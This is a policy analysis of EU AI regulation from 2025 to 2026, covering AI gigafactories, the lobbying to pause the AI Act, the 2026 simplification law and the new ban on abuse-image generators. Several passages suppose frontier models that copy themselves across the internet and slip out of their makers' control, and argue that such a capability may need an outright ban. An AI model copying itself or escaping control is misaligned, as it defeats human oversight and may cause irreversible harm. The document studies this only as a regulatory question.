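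The Commission's most ambitious targets were for computing. It had already chosen 13 AI factories, which would more than triple the AI computing capacity of the EU's public supercomputer network. Their largest machines have up to 25,000 advanced processors, and a gigafactory would have more than 100,000. The Commission also wanted to at least triple Europe's total data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centre permits often take more than four years to get, so the planned law would simplify them for efficient projects.

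By a rough calculation, a gigafactory could train a model that falls into the AI Act's strictest category, systemic risk, in about three days. The Act sets the threshold for that category at 10^25 operations. If each processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for 2025 chips, then 100,000 of them would perform 4 × 10^19 a second and reach the threshold in 250,000 seconds. Even the largest AI factory could reach it in 12 days. Nearly every model that justified the cost of a gigafactory would therefore count as a systemic-risk model.

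The Commission expected the next generation of models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that matches human capabilities on complex and varied tasks, and it treated this progress as a reason to invest. It did not discuss anywhere in the plan what such a system might do if its makers lost control of it, or whether some capabilities should stay off limits in publicly funded centres. In 2023, the Commission's president had cited experts who compared the risk from AI to nuclear war. In 2025, the Commission planned public support for more powerful models without mentioning that risk, which is a much clearer change than its promise to cut red tape.

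The gigafactories could also change the EU's interests. In early 2025, a ban on training some kind of frontier model would have affected almost only foreign companies, so the EU would have lost little. Once European taxpayers and investors have put billions into centres for training such models, the same ban could threaten their investment. The effect may be small, because a ban on one dangerous capability would leave most uses of a gigafactory untouched and Europe may not reach the frontier anyway. The €20 billion fund averages €4 billion for each of five centres, while Draghi reported estimates that training a single model could cost $10 billion by the end of the decade.

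*AI Continent Action Plan*, a page by the think tank Open Future that tracks the EU's progress on the plan, describes the plan as a "strategic shift" that emphasises industrial competitiveness "alongside regulation". "Alongside" was accurate in spring 2025, when the Commission had changed its priorities but had not yet proposed changing any duty in the AI Act.

The plan covers international policy in one paragraph of its conclusion. The European Commission says there that the EU seeks to lead global efforts on AI by supporting innovation, "ensuring trust through guardrails" and developing global governance. It also wants to work with like-minded countries to promote safe and trustworthy AI. These statements are compatible with either supporting or opposing a treaty against self-copying models. The plan omits the two specific ideas from 2023, a global panel and minimum standards.

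The Commission adopted the Apply AI Strategy in October 2025, putting about €1 billion behind Draghi's industrial programme. The strategy encouraged companies and public bodies to consider AI first when looking for a way to solve a problem. In April the Commission had named its priority sectors, including manufacturing, energy, farming, medicines and defence, as well as public services such as healthcare and education.

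### Would easier compliance strengthen the AI Act?

In the plan's section on regulation, the European Commission argues that the Act's success will depend mainly on "how workable its rules are in practice". A small company that can't work out what the law requires will either break it by accident or avoid AI, and neither outcome protects anyone. The Commission adds that safe, high-quality AI is a selling point for European companies. This is its answer to the possible criticism that a government which keeps promising to cut red tape has stopped believing in its own rules.

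The Commission's main new measure was the AI Act Service Desk, which it planned to open in July 2025. Companies and public authorities would get answers suited to their case from a team in the AI Office, along with decision trees and other self-assessment tools. The Commission also promised templates, training courses, faster work on technical standards, and guidance on how the Act fits with other laws, such as the one on medical devices. A footnote in the plan wrongly gives February 2026 as the start date for the Act's bans, which took effect in February 2025.

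Freshfields gives examples of duplication that simplification could remove. After a security breach, a company may have to report the same incident to several authorities under the GDPR, the EU's cybersecurity law and the AI Act, with a different deadline for each. It may also have to write overlapping risk assessments and answer to several regulators about the same activity. A single reporting portal would save the company money without weakening any protection, and regulators might learn of breaches sooner.

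The Commission's argument is a good one for helping companies comply with the law. It may also apply abroad, because other governments are unlikely to copy a law that European companies can't follow. But it doesn't justify removing a legal duty, and in April 2025 the Commission hadn't said whether "simplification" would include that. The argument also has little to do with frontier developers, who can afford lawyers and won't rely on a help desk.

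The Commission also wrote that, "in principle", the EU should gain experience with the Act and evaluate its effects before considering any new AI legislation. This is a reason not to loosen rules that nobody has tried yet, but also a reason not to add a ban on self-copying models. The second consequence is more worrying for frontier AI, because waiting for experience makes sense when mistakes are small and reversible, and the harm from a model that has copied itself across the internet may be large and irreversible.

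The Commission had said the EU should learn from experience before passing new laws, but it soon stopped applying that principle to loosening the rules. In November 2025, before the high-risk rules had applied to anyone, it proposed the changes that became the simplification law. It could reply that amending an old law isn't the same as passing a new one, but its reason for waiting applies just as well to amendments.

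### AI as a matter of independence

By September 2025 the theme had shifted from growth to power. Von der Leyen opened her State of the Union speech with "Europe is in a fight" and spoke mostly about Ukraine, defence, trade and energy. In a short passage on AI, she said that a European AI was essential for the continent's future independence, promised massive investment in gigafactories, and looked forward to receiving a declaration from technology executives that day. She worried that promising start-ups run out of European capital and turn to foreign investors. She also said that the simplification packages proposed so far would save companies €8 billion a year, and that a digital package was coming.

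She did not mention the AI Act, any danger from AI or any international limit on it. Some of these omissions have fairly innocent explanations. The UN General Assembly had voted two weeks earlier to create a scientific panel on AI, close to what she had proposed in 2023, so she had no need to ask for one again. The Global Call for AI Red Lines came out later that month, so she wasn't ignoring it. The Commission's work on frontier safety also continued regardless of what its president said, since the Act's duties on general-purpose models had begun to apply in August.

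Von der Leyen was still willing to restrict a technology when she saw a danger that voters recognised. In the same speech she said she would ask experts whether children should be kept off social media below a certain age, as with smoking and drinking, and insisted that Europe would set its own digital rules whatever the US thought of them. A general loss of interest in regulating technology therefore doesn't explain the silence.

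She also called on Europe "to step up where others have stepped away" in scientific research and global health, for which she announced a new international initiative. She didn't include international AI safety, though it would have fitted well because the US had refused to sign even the mild statement in Paris.

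## Who asked for the AI Act to be paused, and what did they want paused?

Company heads, trade associations and several governments had been asking for a pause to the AI Act since June 2025 when Draghi called for one in September. "Pause" has two meanings in AI policy, with nearly opposite effects.

The people who wanted to pause the AI Act wanted to delay its legal duties, so that companies could keep building and selling AI in the meantime. In Brussels this was known as "stopping the clock". Campaigners who worry about frontier AI usually use "pause" to mean a pause in development. An open letter of March 2023, for example, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

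Pausing the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models would let a company train a model that can copy itself and sell it in the EU without having to test for self-copying first, whereas under a pause in development nobody would train such a model. Someone could consistently want both pauses.

### The company letter of July 2025

On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies published a letter asking von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop", as Euronews reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025). The EU AI Champions Initiative, led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, organised the letter. The initiative was also behind most of the investment that von der Leyen announced in Paris. The copy of the letter on its website has 58 names, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz, as well as a sugar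 producer, a jigsaw puzzle maker and several trade associations.

The signatories wanted to delay the rules for general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and for high-risk systems, due in August 2026. General-purpose models include those with systemic risk, so the signatories were asking the EU to wait until August 2027 to apply the only part of the Act that covers models that can copy themselves. They didn't separate the duties for systemic-risk models from the lighter ones, such as documentation, that apply to every general-purpose model, and they didn't discuss severe dangers.

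Few of the signatories make such models. One that does is Mistral, the French AI developer, which had an obvious interest in the delay. It is harder to see why an airline or a bank would want one, because the AI Act also requires model providers to give technical information to the companies that build on their models, and some signatories were asking to wait two more years for information they could have used.

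The signatories wanted the delay for two reasons. It would give companies time for "reasonable implementation" while officials finished the guidelines and standards, and it would give the Commission time for "further simplification of the new rules". The second reason goes well beyond a postponement, because the signatories hoped the duties would be lighter when the delay ended.

A few days earlier, dozens of start-ups, including the AI video company Synthesia and the coding company Lovable, had made a similar request in a letter published on the news site Sifted, according to BeBeez. They wanted a pause with no fixed end date, lasting until the law was clear, and cited the delay to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, the regulatory news service MLex reported.

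The trade associations also concentrated on general-purpose models. CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, told the Commission on 5 June that the August deadline left too little time because the Code was still missing (Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*). Later that month it asked EU leaders for a pause "to get the Act right" (InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*). Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, supported a delay too and argued that compliance costs were already hurting developers and small businesses, although most of the Act didn't yet apply.

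### What governments wanted

Ministers formally discussed a pause in Luxembourg on 6 June 2025. Czechia made the broadest request. Andrews reports that its deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, suggested a two-year delay for every part of the Act that didn't yet apply, including the duties on general-purpose models. But *AI Regulation*, from the German technology site heise online, reports that he asked to postpone only some of those parts.

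Poland, which was chairing the Council's meetings, promoted a delay for "certain parts" of the Act (Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*). Its deputy digital minister told MLex that any delay should depend on progress with the tools that companies need to comply with it. He counted the Code of Practice among those tools, so the Polish idea could also have covered general-purpose models.

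Germany's position was more limited. Its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was "very open" to longer deadlines because the technical standards were late (Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025)). Those standards mainly concern high-risk systems. Spain supported simplification but not deregulation. Its digital minister, Óscar López, said, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

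Sweden's Ulf Kristersson was the first head of government to ask for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause* (2025), though it is unclear how hard he pushed for it. On 23 June he told the Swedish parliament's EU committee that the AI Act was an example of confusing EU rules, because it would take effect without common standards. He feared that Europe would fall further behind and that companies would keep new products off the European market (Riksdag's *Information och samråd inför möte i Europeiska rådet den 26–27 juni 2025* (2025)). Two days later his office confirmed that he would raise a pause with the other EU leaders. But his minister Jessica Rosencrantz later told the committee only that he had raised the need to get common standards in place (Riksdag's *Återrapport från möte i Europeiska rådet den 26–27 juni 2025* (2025)).

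Kristersson's complaint about standards concerned high-risk systems. A week later, the start-up founders quoted him in support of a pause, but their reason was that the Code for general-purpose models was late. The Code is separate from the standards and applies to a different set of companies.

By the autumn, governments' requests for a pause mostly concerned the high-risk rules. Denmark took over the Council's chair in July, and in October its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, defended a pause, arguing that companies lacked the standards for high-risk systems. "It's our fault if we're not ready", she said. Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* lists Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as also in favour of pausing parts of the Act.

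France and Germany gave the idea much more weight on 18 November, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said both governments supported a one-year delay for high-risk systems (Brandstätter (2025), in *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*). She wanted to give companies time to adapt and spare them legal uncertainty, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, welcomed the postponement (heise online's *Sovereignty Summit*).

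None of the ministers in these reports asked specifically to delay the systemic-risk duties. A request could have covered those duties only where the minister asked to delay everything still pending or unfinished.

### Why late standards are a good argument

The AI Act sets fairly general requirements for high-risk systems. The maker of hiring software, for instance, must check its training data for bias, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and let a person oversee the system. A technical standard turns these requirements into instructions an engineer can follow, such as which tests to run and what to record. The law presumes that a company following an official European standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

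At a Commission press briefing in July 2025, a journalist said that nobody expected these standards before the summer of 2026, and the spokesman couldn't give another date. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so a company would have had a few weeks at best to read the standards, change its product, test it and write the documentation.

The same journalist said that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy, had told Politico that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. If the standards arrived in summer 2026, the rules would apply from summer 2027, the one-year delay that France and Germany later supported.

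Stage Olsen exaggerated when she asked what the point was "if they can't comply", because companies may comply without a standard. But a small firm that guesses wrong about how to comply may have to rebuild its product. The Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv (2025), adds that national authorities might interpret the rules differently, which would impose high costs on companies. Draghi's best evidence against EU regulation was about this kind of fragmentation.

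The argument justifies a delay of about a year for high-risk systems, but it is much weaker for general-purpose models, where the Code of Practice serves a similar purpose to the standards. The Code was also late. It was due by 2 May 2025, and the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for those models began. That ten-week delay might justify an extension of the same length, but the company heads asked for two years, and the best reason for delaying those duties no longer applied once the Code was published.

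Some critics wanted a different law, so finished standards wouldn't have satisfied them. *Should the EU pause its AI Act?*, published by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, discusses an article by Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission before leaving. Mazzini wanted the EU to halt the Act and write a better law, if it needed one at all. ECIPE supports much of this but rejects what it takes to be his view that the provisions on general-purpose models are the whole problem. It also objects to the Act's basic legal concepts.

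### The opponents' reply

On 9 July, more than 40 organisations and nine individual experts, most of them academics, asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act. The signatories of 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights network EDRi.

Companies' experts play a large part in writing technical standards, and the signatories held that industry was mainly responsible for the delay that companies were now using as a reason to stop the clock. The letter doesn't show that anyone worked slowly on purpose. It supports the charge mostly with complaints about industry's influence over the process, which is not the same as causing the delay. Start-ups with nobody on the committees aren't to blame either. But making the rules wait for the standards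 would give the companies that help write them an incentive to work slowly, because they would gain some control over when the rules start.

The signatories also argued that a delay would take away protection that elected lawmakers had agreed on after years of negotiation. Those who asked for a delay wrote mostly about the disadvantages of acting too early and said little about who would be harmed by waiting.

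The opponents feared that a delay would turn into a rewrite, and they had a precedent. Earlier in 2025 the Commission had proposed to simplify the EU's laws on corporate sustainability. In *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* (2025), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe argues that the proposal removed the core purpose of those laws, although the Commission had originally aimed only to reduce overlaps. She worries that the same might happen to the reporting of serious incidents under the AI Act. A company could describe this reporting as paperwork, but it helps authorities find harms that earlier checks missed. The company heads' request for "further simplification" during the pause makes her fear reasonable.

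Talk of a delay may also have made a delay more necessary. CDT Europe described a "vicious circle" in which governments that expect a pause put off appointing the authorities that will enforce the Act. Those governments could later cite their own unreadiness as grounds for more time. Virkkunen said at the June meeting that the uncertainty had already made companies less willing to engage with the process, too.

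People in the Parliament were divided, and even those who disliked the timetable didn't necessarily want to change it. Kai Zenner, head of staff for the German member Axel Voss, told Andrews that Voss had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short. Zenner still thought regulators should implement the law as well as they could. He thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans after "just a little bit of opposition". The same concern applies to international limits, because other governments have less reason to accept a rule that the EU might drop under pressure.

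Opponents of the pause wrote mainly about fundamental rights and consumer protection. Their joint letter doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. The earlier *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) defended a broad reading of systemic risk, but it stressed democracy and fundamental rights alongside health and safety. In the dispute over the pause, the two sides never debated whether to prohibit dangerous frontier models.

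### How the Commission changed its answer

At the June meeting, Virkkunen said that if standards and guidelines weren't ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". But on 4 July, a day after the company letter, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "There is no grace period. There is no pause" (European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025)).

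Regnier's reason was that the deadlines were written into law, so there was "very little we can do about it". This was misleading, because the Commission proposes changes to EU laws, and it proposed changing these deadlines less than five months later. He was, however, willing to discuss when companies would start to follow the Code, and he mentioned a simplification package due later in the year. When journalists pointed out that Virkkunen had promised a decision on the delay for the following month, he didn't contradict her.

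On 22 September, six days after Draghi's speech, a Commission director, Yvo Volman, told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "overall moratorium" on the Act (Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025)). His wording did not rule out a partial one. The next day Denmark's government, as chair of the Council, sent the other governments a note asking whether the late standards could justify a pause, and they disagreed with one another (Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*).

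On 19 November the Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a delay of at most 16 months (SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025)). It argued, as the Danish and German ministers had, that companies couldn't reasonably be expected to comply before the standards were ready.

But the Commission already knew in July that the standards would be late, so their lateness can't by itself explain why it changed its answer. One possible reason is that a delay needs the Council's agreement, and more governments had come out in favour by November. The Franco-German statement came only a day before the proposal, too late to have shaped it, though the two governments had probably made their views known in private. The Commission may also have wanted to protect the duties on general-purpose models.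 In July these were four weeks from taking effect, and agreeing to a pause would have put them in doubt. The high-risk deadline was 13 months away, so a decision on it could wait. If that was the Commission's thinking, its reversal was smaller than Regnier's words suggest.

Large American companies pressed for a delay through their associations, as did the US government (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*). European manufacturers, start-ups and nine EU governments had also backed some form of delay. Reuters therefore overstated Big Tech's role when its headline attributed the change to "Big Tech pushback" (Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), in *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027*).

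The late standards were reason enough to delay the high-risk rules, but the Commission also had other reasons, and it presented the delay as part of the competitiveness turn. Two days after the proposal, it showed national officials slides that described simplification as "a support tool to EU competitiveness" and cited an October request for more simplification, including of digital rules (European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025)). It expected the whole digital package, which also covers data and cybersecurity, to save businesses €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

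The company heads got less than they had asked for. The Commission offered to delay the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months instead of two years, and the duties on models with systemic risk had already begun on schedule in August.

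## What did the simplification law of 2026 change in the AI Act?

The simplification law delays the AI Act's high-risk rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring, and by 12 months for AI inside regulated products such as lifts. It also lightens several smaller duties, gives the AI Office more power over some AI systems, and bans two kinds of system. It leaves the duties on frontier models almost unchanged.

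### From proposal to law

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November, proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. If the Parliament and the Council hadn't agreed on a delay by then, companies would have had to obey rules that lawmakers were about to postpone.

Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April 2026, but they were still arguing about products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal on 6 May, the date in the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026), and the Commission announced it the next day. On 16 June the Parliament approved the agreed text, which replaced the amendments it had adopted in March (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial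 intelligence* (2026)).

The Council followed on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. Lawyers' edits after the deal were "mainly technical", according to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The process took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the AI Act.

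### The main changes

| Subject | Original AI Act | Commission proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards and other support are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
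| AI literacy | Companies must do their best to ensure that staff know enough about AI | Governments and the Commission encourage companies to do so | Companies must support staff in learning about AI, but needn't guarantee any level of knowledge |
| Registration of systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules | Provider enters the system in an EU database | No registration | Registration with less information |
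| Smaller firms | Simpler documents and lower maximum fines for small and medium-sized firms | Similar relief for "small mid-caps", firms with up to 749 employees | Much the same, but small mid-caps get no relief on fines for prohibited practices |
| Overlap with product-safety law | Both sets of rules apply to products such as machinery and medical devices | Mostly procedural fixes | Machinery leaves the AI Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission may switch off duplicated duties for other products |
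| AI Office | Supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model | Becomes sole supervisor of most of these, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines | As proposed, but also covers companies in the same group, with more exceptions and detailed powers to inspect and fine |

Governments wanted more certainty than a start date tied to the standards would give. Denmark and Ireland both favoured fixed dates in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working paper with comments from 21 governments. The final law therefore sets fixed dates, which give every company the longest delay the Commission had offered, even if the standards arrive early. But the companies that help to write the standards can't gain extra time by working slowly.

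The Parliament and the Council undid some of the Commission's cuts. Estonia objected to moving the AI literacy duty from companies to governments, arguing that such literacy "is necessary for competitiveness". The final law keeps a duty on companies, but it is so weak that a firm could probably claim to have complied by running one short course.

Registration matters because providers can exempt themselves from the high-risk rules. A company may decide that a system used in a high-risk area isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task. An entry in the database lets outsiders see that decision. The Commission proposed abolishing the entry and leaving only an internal assessment that authorities could request. The final law keeps the entry but drops the list of countries where the system is on sale and the short summary of the provider's reasons. The provider still has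 to name the exemption it relies on. But a journalist or a rejected job applicant would most want to check the reasons, and leaving them out saves the provider very little work.

The biggest permanent changes concern products. Machinery makers will no longer follow the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties may be dropped because another law already protects people equally well. Under the final text, these limits on AI Act duties must not reduce the overall level of protection.

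Lawmakers also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. This is sensible for a lift that uses AI to shorten waiting times, but it could cause disputes where a company describes a feature as a convenience and users come to rely on it for safety.

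Although the law is broadly deregulatory, it gives the AI Office new powers. The office now supervises, for instance, a chatbot sold by the company that trained its underlying model. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and order access to an AI system. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal. Before the amendment, the Act left many of these details to general product-safety law. The law also promises the office "adequate resources", without giving a figure.

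### What stayed the same for general-purpose models

The simplification law does not amend Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the duties on providers of general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk. It also leaves unchanged the Commission's powers to investigate and fine these providers under Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101, which still took effect on 2 August 2026.

In the chapter on general-purpose models, the simplification law amends only Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission could previously give a code general validity across the EU through a formal legal act. Now it only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the recitals, codes have limited legal effect and don't need formal approval. The law did not change the legal duties of a provider whose model can copy itself.

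### A firm that sells hiring software

Suppose a company with 400 employees and a yearly turnover of €80 million sells software that ranks job applicants. The software is high-risk under both versions of the Act. Before selling it, the firm must:

- assess and reduce its risks, including the risk of discrimination;
- check the training data for bias;
- write technical documentation and make the software keep logs;
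- design it so that a person can oversee it and overrule its rankings;
- test its accuracy and security;
- run a quality management system, check the product against all these requirements and register it.

After the sale, the firm must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents. It was due to start doing all this on 2 August 2026 but now has until 2 December 2027.

Because the firm is a small mid-cap, it may also use a simplified form for the technical documentation. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules used to be €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever was higher, so this firm risked €15 million. For small mid-caps, the maximum is now whichever is lower, which for this firm is 3% of its €80 million turnover, or €2.4 million.

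Some rules apply to the firm without delay. Selling a tool that infers applicants' emotions from video interviews is prohibited, and the firm would still risk the full €35 million fine for doing so. If applicants talk to a chatbot, the firm must design it so that they know it's a machine. The law gives companies until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of generative systems that were already on sale. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes that the extra time doesn't apply to other transparency duties.

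The delay could last much longer than 16 months for some products. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market when the rules begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterward. If the firm sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design in 2028 and later without meeting the high-risk requirements. The original Act had the same exemption, but only for products launched before August 2026. The delay extends it to hiring products launched in the following 16 months, which could be exempt permanently.

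Software changes often, so many of these exemptions won't last, but only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline to comply, 2 August 2030. The rule also gives firms a reason to leave old products alone, and those may be the ones most in need of better tests for bias. Employers who use the software are exempt too, so they wouldn't have to follow the Act's usual requirement to tell applicants that a high-risk system helped to assess them. Applicants can still rely on privacy and discrimination law, but it's hard to bring a discrimination claim over software you don't know about.

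### Why a deregulatory law added a prohibition

The Commission's proposal contained no new ban. Public anger grew in January 2026 after people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people on a large scale. By February, Spain had proposed in the Council that the simplification law prohibit systems that generate such material.

Using this law was practical because any new prohibition needed legislation, and this bill already amended the AI Act and had to pass by August. A separate bill would have needed its own Commission proposal and round of negotiations.

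The governments' comments in the Council of the EU's working paper show how they weighed the ban against the deadline:

- **Ireland** wanted the ban in the law, with careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.
- **Belgium** supported Spain's aim but didn't want it to delay the law, and was waiting for the Council's lawyers to assess whether the ban could go in.
- **Slovenia** also supported the aim, and warned against duplicating EU laws that already deal with such material.
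- **Finland** opposed anything that could complicate and delay the law, and gave new prohibited practices as an example.

Finland objected because of the timing. It wanted companies and public bodies to know well before August which rules would apply, and it didn't argue that such systems should stay legal. Its concern was justified, since the law took effect only six days before the August deadline, although the late-April delay came from the dispute over product safety.

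The reasons given in the recitals for including the ban in a simplification law are that it protects women and children and that it clarifies companies' obligations, which helps with "implementation challenges". The second reason is weak, because without the ban companies would have had one fewer rule to implement.

The ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images applies from 2 December 2026. A provider whose system isn't intended for such material can comply by building in adequate safeguards. Users break the ban only if they set out to create the material. The recitals list possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse requests and filtering its output. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its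 likelihood.

That standard would be much weaker for a model that can copy itself, because after a single failure the provider may never be able to delete all the copies. A failed image filter may badly harm a victim, but the provider can repair it before the next request. The best available safeguards against self-copying could also be poor, and a provider that used them could still argue that it had matched the state of the art. A ban on self-copying models would need to set a minimum reliability for the safeguards or forbid the capability outright.

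The new prohibition shows that the competitiveness turn hasn't stopped the EU from adopting new bans. Lawmakers added it within months to a bill meant to help business. But the ban was easy to support because the victims were real and visible, hardly anyone defended the products, and few European companies stood to lose money. A prohibition on a frontier capability would have none of these advantages until the capability had hurt someone.

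### The Commission's review of the prohibited practices

The European Commission published its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) on 20 May 2026, two weeks after negotiators agreed on the new ban. It was the first of the yearly reviews that Article 112 of the AI Act requires.

The Commission would consider a new prohibition only if an AI practice undermined EU values or fundamental rights, was not on the current list of prohibited practices, and fell into a gap in other EU laws that made a ban necessary. It then gathered evidence by asking the member governments in May 2025, holding a public consultation that summer, and examining 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in an OECD database that draws mostly on news reports.

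Most of the governments that took part saw no need for new bans, mainly because the existing ones had applied for only a few months. The public consultation drew 547 responses, and just over 10% of respondents proposed additional bans. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the current list, so the result is poor evidence of how many respondents were satisfied.

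The incidents were more informative. The Commission set aside almost half because they fell outside the AI Act or other EU laws covered them. About 30% deserved a closer look, and around two-thirds of those, roughly 760 incidents, were relevant to the prohibitions. Among these, the Commission found the only clear gap in the prohibitions, which didn't cover sexual deepfakes of real people or child sexual abuse material. The Act already banned AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, but a system that makes a fake nude image doesn't manipulate the person shown into doing anything.

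The Commission called this a "potential regulatory gap" that needed further analysis, although negotiators had already agreed on how to close it, so the review can't have persuaded them. It still supports their decision, because the evidence predates the outcry over Grok. It also raises the question of why the Commission, which had been collecting this evidence since the spring, left the ban out of its November 2025 proposal.

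The review records no request to ban a frontier capability. The closest was a suggestion from one government, which the Commission doesn't name, to ban AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could, for example, damage critical infrastructure. The Commission answered that existing EU law seemed to cover the risk well enough, citing cybersecurity legislation and a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. It marked the issue for further monitoring.

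This is a reasonable answer for a tool built to attack computers, because the 2013 directive already makes it a crime to produce or sell such a tool for that purpose. The answer doesn't cover a general-purpose model that is very good at writing malware but that its maker sells for ordinary programming. The government's suggestion didn't cover such a model either, since it applied only to systems *intended* for malware. In the terms used earlier, it was a use ban, and nobody had proposed a capability ban.

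The Commission describes only some of the suggestions it received in the consultation, so we can't be sure that nobody asked for such a ban. The consultation was also mainly about the high-risk rules, so people who worry about frontier models had little reason to take part. Either the question never came up or the Commission didn't think it worth reporting, so the review is no evidence that the Commission rejected a ban.

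The Commission's method would make such a ban hard to recommend anyway, because it excluded incidents that presented only "hypothetical risks" and had caused no harm when reported. This exclusion works for hiring software, where lawmakers can respond to a pattern of individual cases, but not for a model that copies itself, where the first real incident may already be irreversible. The Commission could also find that the duties on systemic-risk models already address self-copying, so the second condition isn't met.

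The review was partly out of date when it appeared. The Commission wrote that it could properly evaluate the prohibitions only after they had applied for at least a year, but by May 2026 they had applied for more than 15 months. The next review is due in 2026 and will be a better test if the Commission looks at tests of model capabilities as well as press reports of past harm.

### Did people lose protection?

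The European Commission says in its announcement of the deal, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), that the new law makes the AI Act easier for businesses to implement while keeping its benefits for safety and fundamental rights. It adds that the new dates will help ensure that standards are in place before the rules start. The organisations that opposed a pause in 2025, by contrast, had predicted that a delay would take away protection and lead to a rewrite of the Act.

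Critics were right about the delay. People assessed by hiring or credit software will go 16 months without safeguards that the original Act had promised them. According to the recitals, the amendments address companies' problems without reducing the level of protection. That is mostly true of the requirements themselves, but the delay reduces protection for anyone harmed before the requirements take effect.

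The size of the loss depends on what would have happened in August 2026 without the new law. Companies would have had to comply without finished standards, and in some countries no authority would have been ready to check on them. The Commission wrote in its review that governments were still choosing the national authorities. Unenforced rules protect people less than they appear to, although many companies would have obeyed them anyway.

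Governments had caused part of that problem themselves, as CDT Europe had warned in 2025. The recitals list the late creation of national authorities as one reason for the delay. The law doesn't prove that any government waited on purpose, but governments that were late benefited from it.

The core requirements for high-risk systems survive with small changes, so the prediction of a rewrite was mostly wrong. The law keeps the duty to report serious incidents, which Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe had feared was at risk, and the European Commission must carry it over into the new machinery rules. Lawmakers also restored a safeguard for sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity or health. The Commission had wanted to let more companies use such data to find bias in their systems where this was "necessary", but the final law again requires it to be "strictly necessary".

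The need for workable rules justifies a delay of about a year and the removal of duplicate procedures. It is not a reason to let products launched during the delay escape the rules for good, or to stop requiring companies to summarise publicly why their systems are exempt. Lawmakers could have kept the new dates and set a final deadline for every high-risk system to comply, as they did for those that public authorities use. That would have given firms time to prepare without rewarding them for selling an old design.

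Two developments in 2027 could still change how much protection people lose. The Commission has to decide which AI Act duties will stop applying to products, and it will have some freedom in judging when another law protects people equally well. The Parliament or the Council can block its decision. The standards also have to be ready before December. If they are late again, companies will have the same argument for a second delay as for the first.

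## Were the rules for the most capable models weakened?

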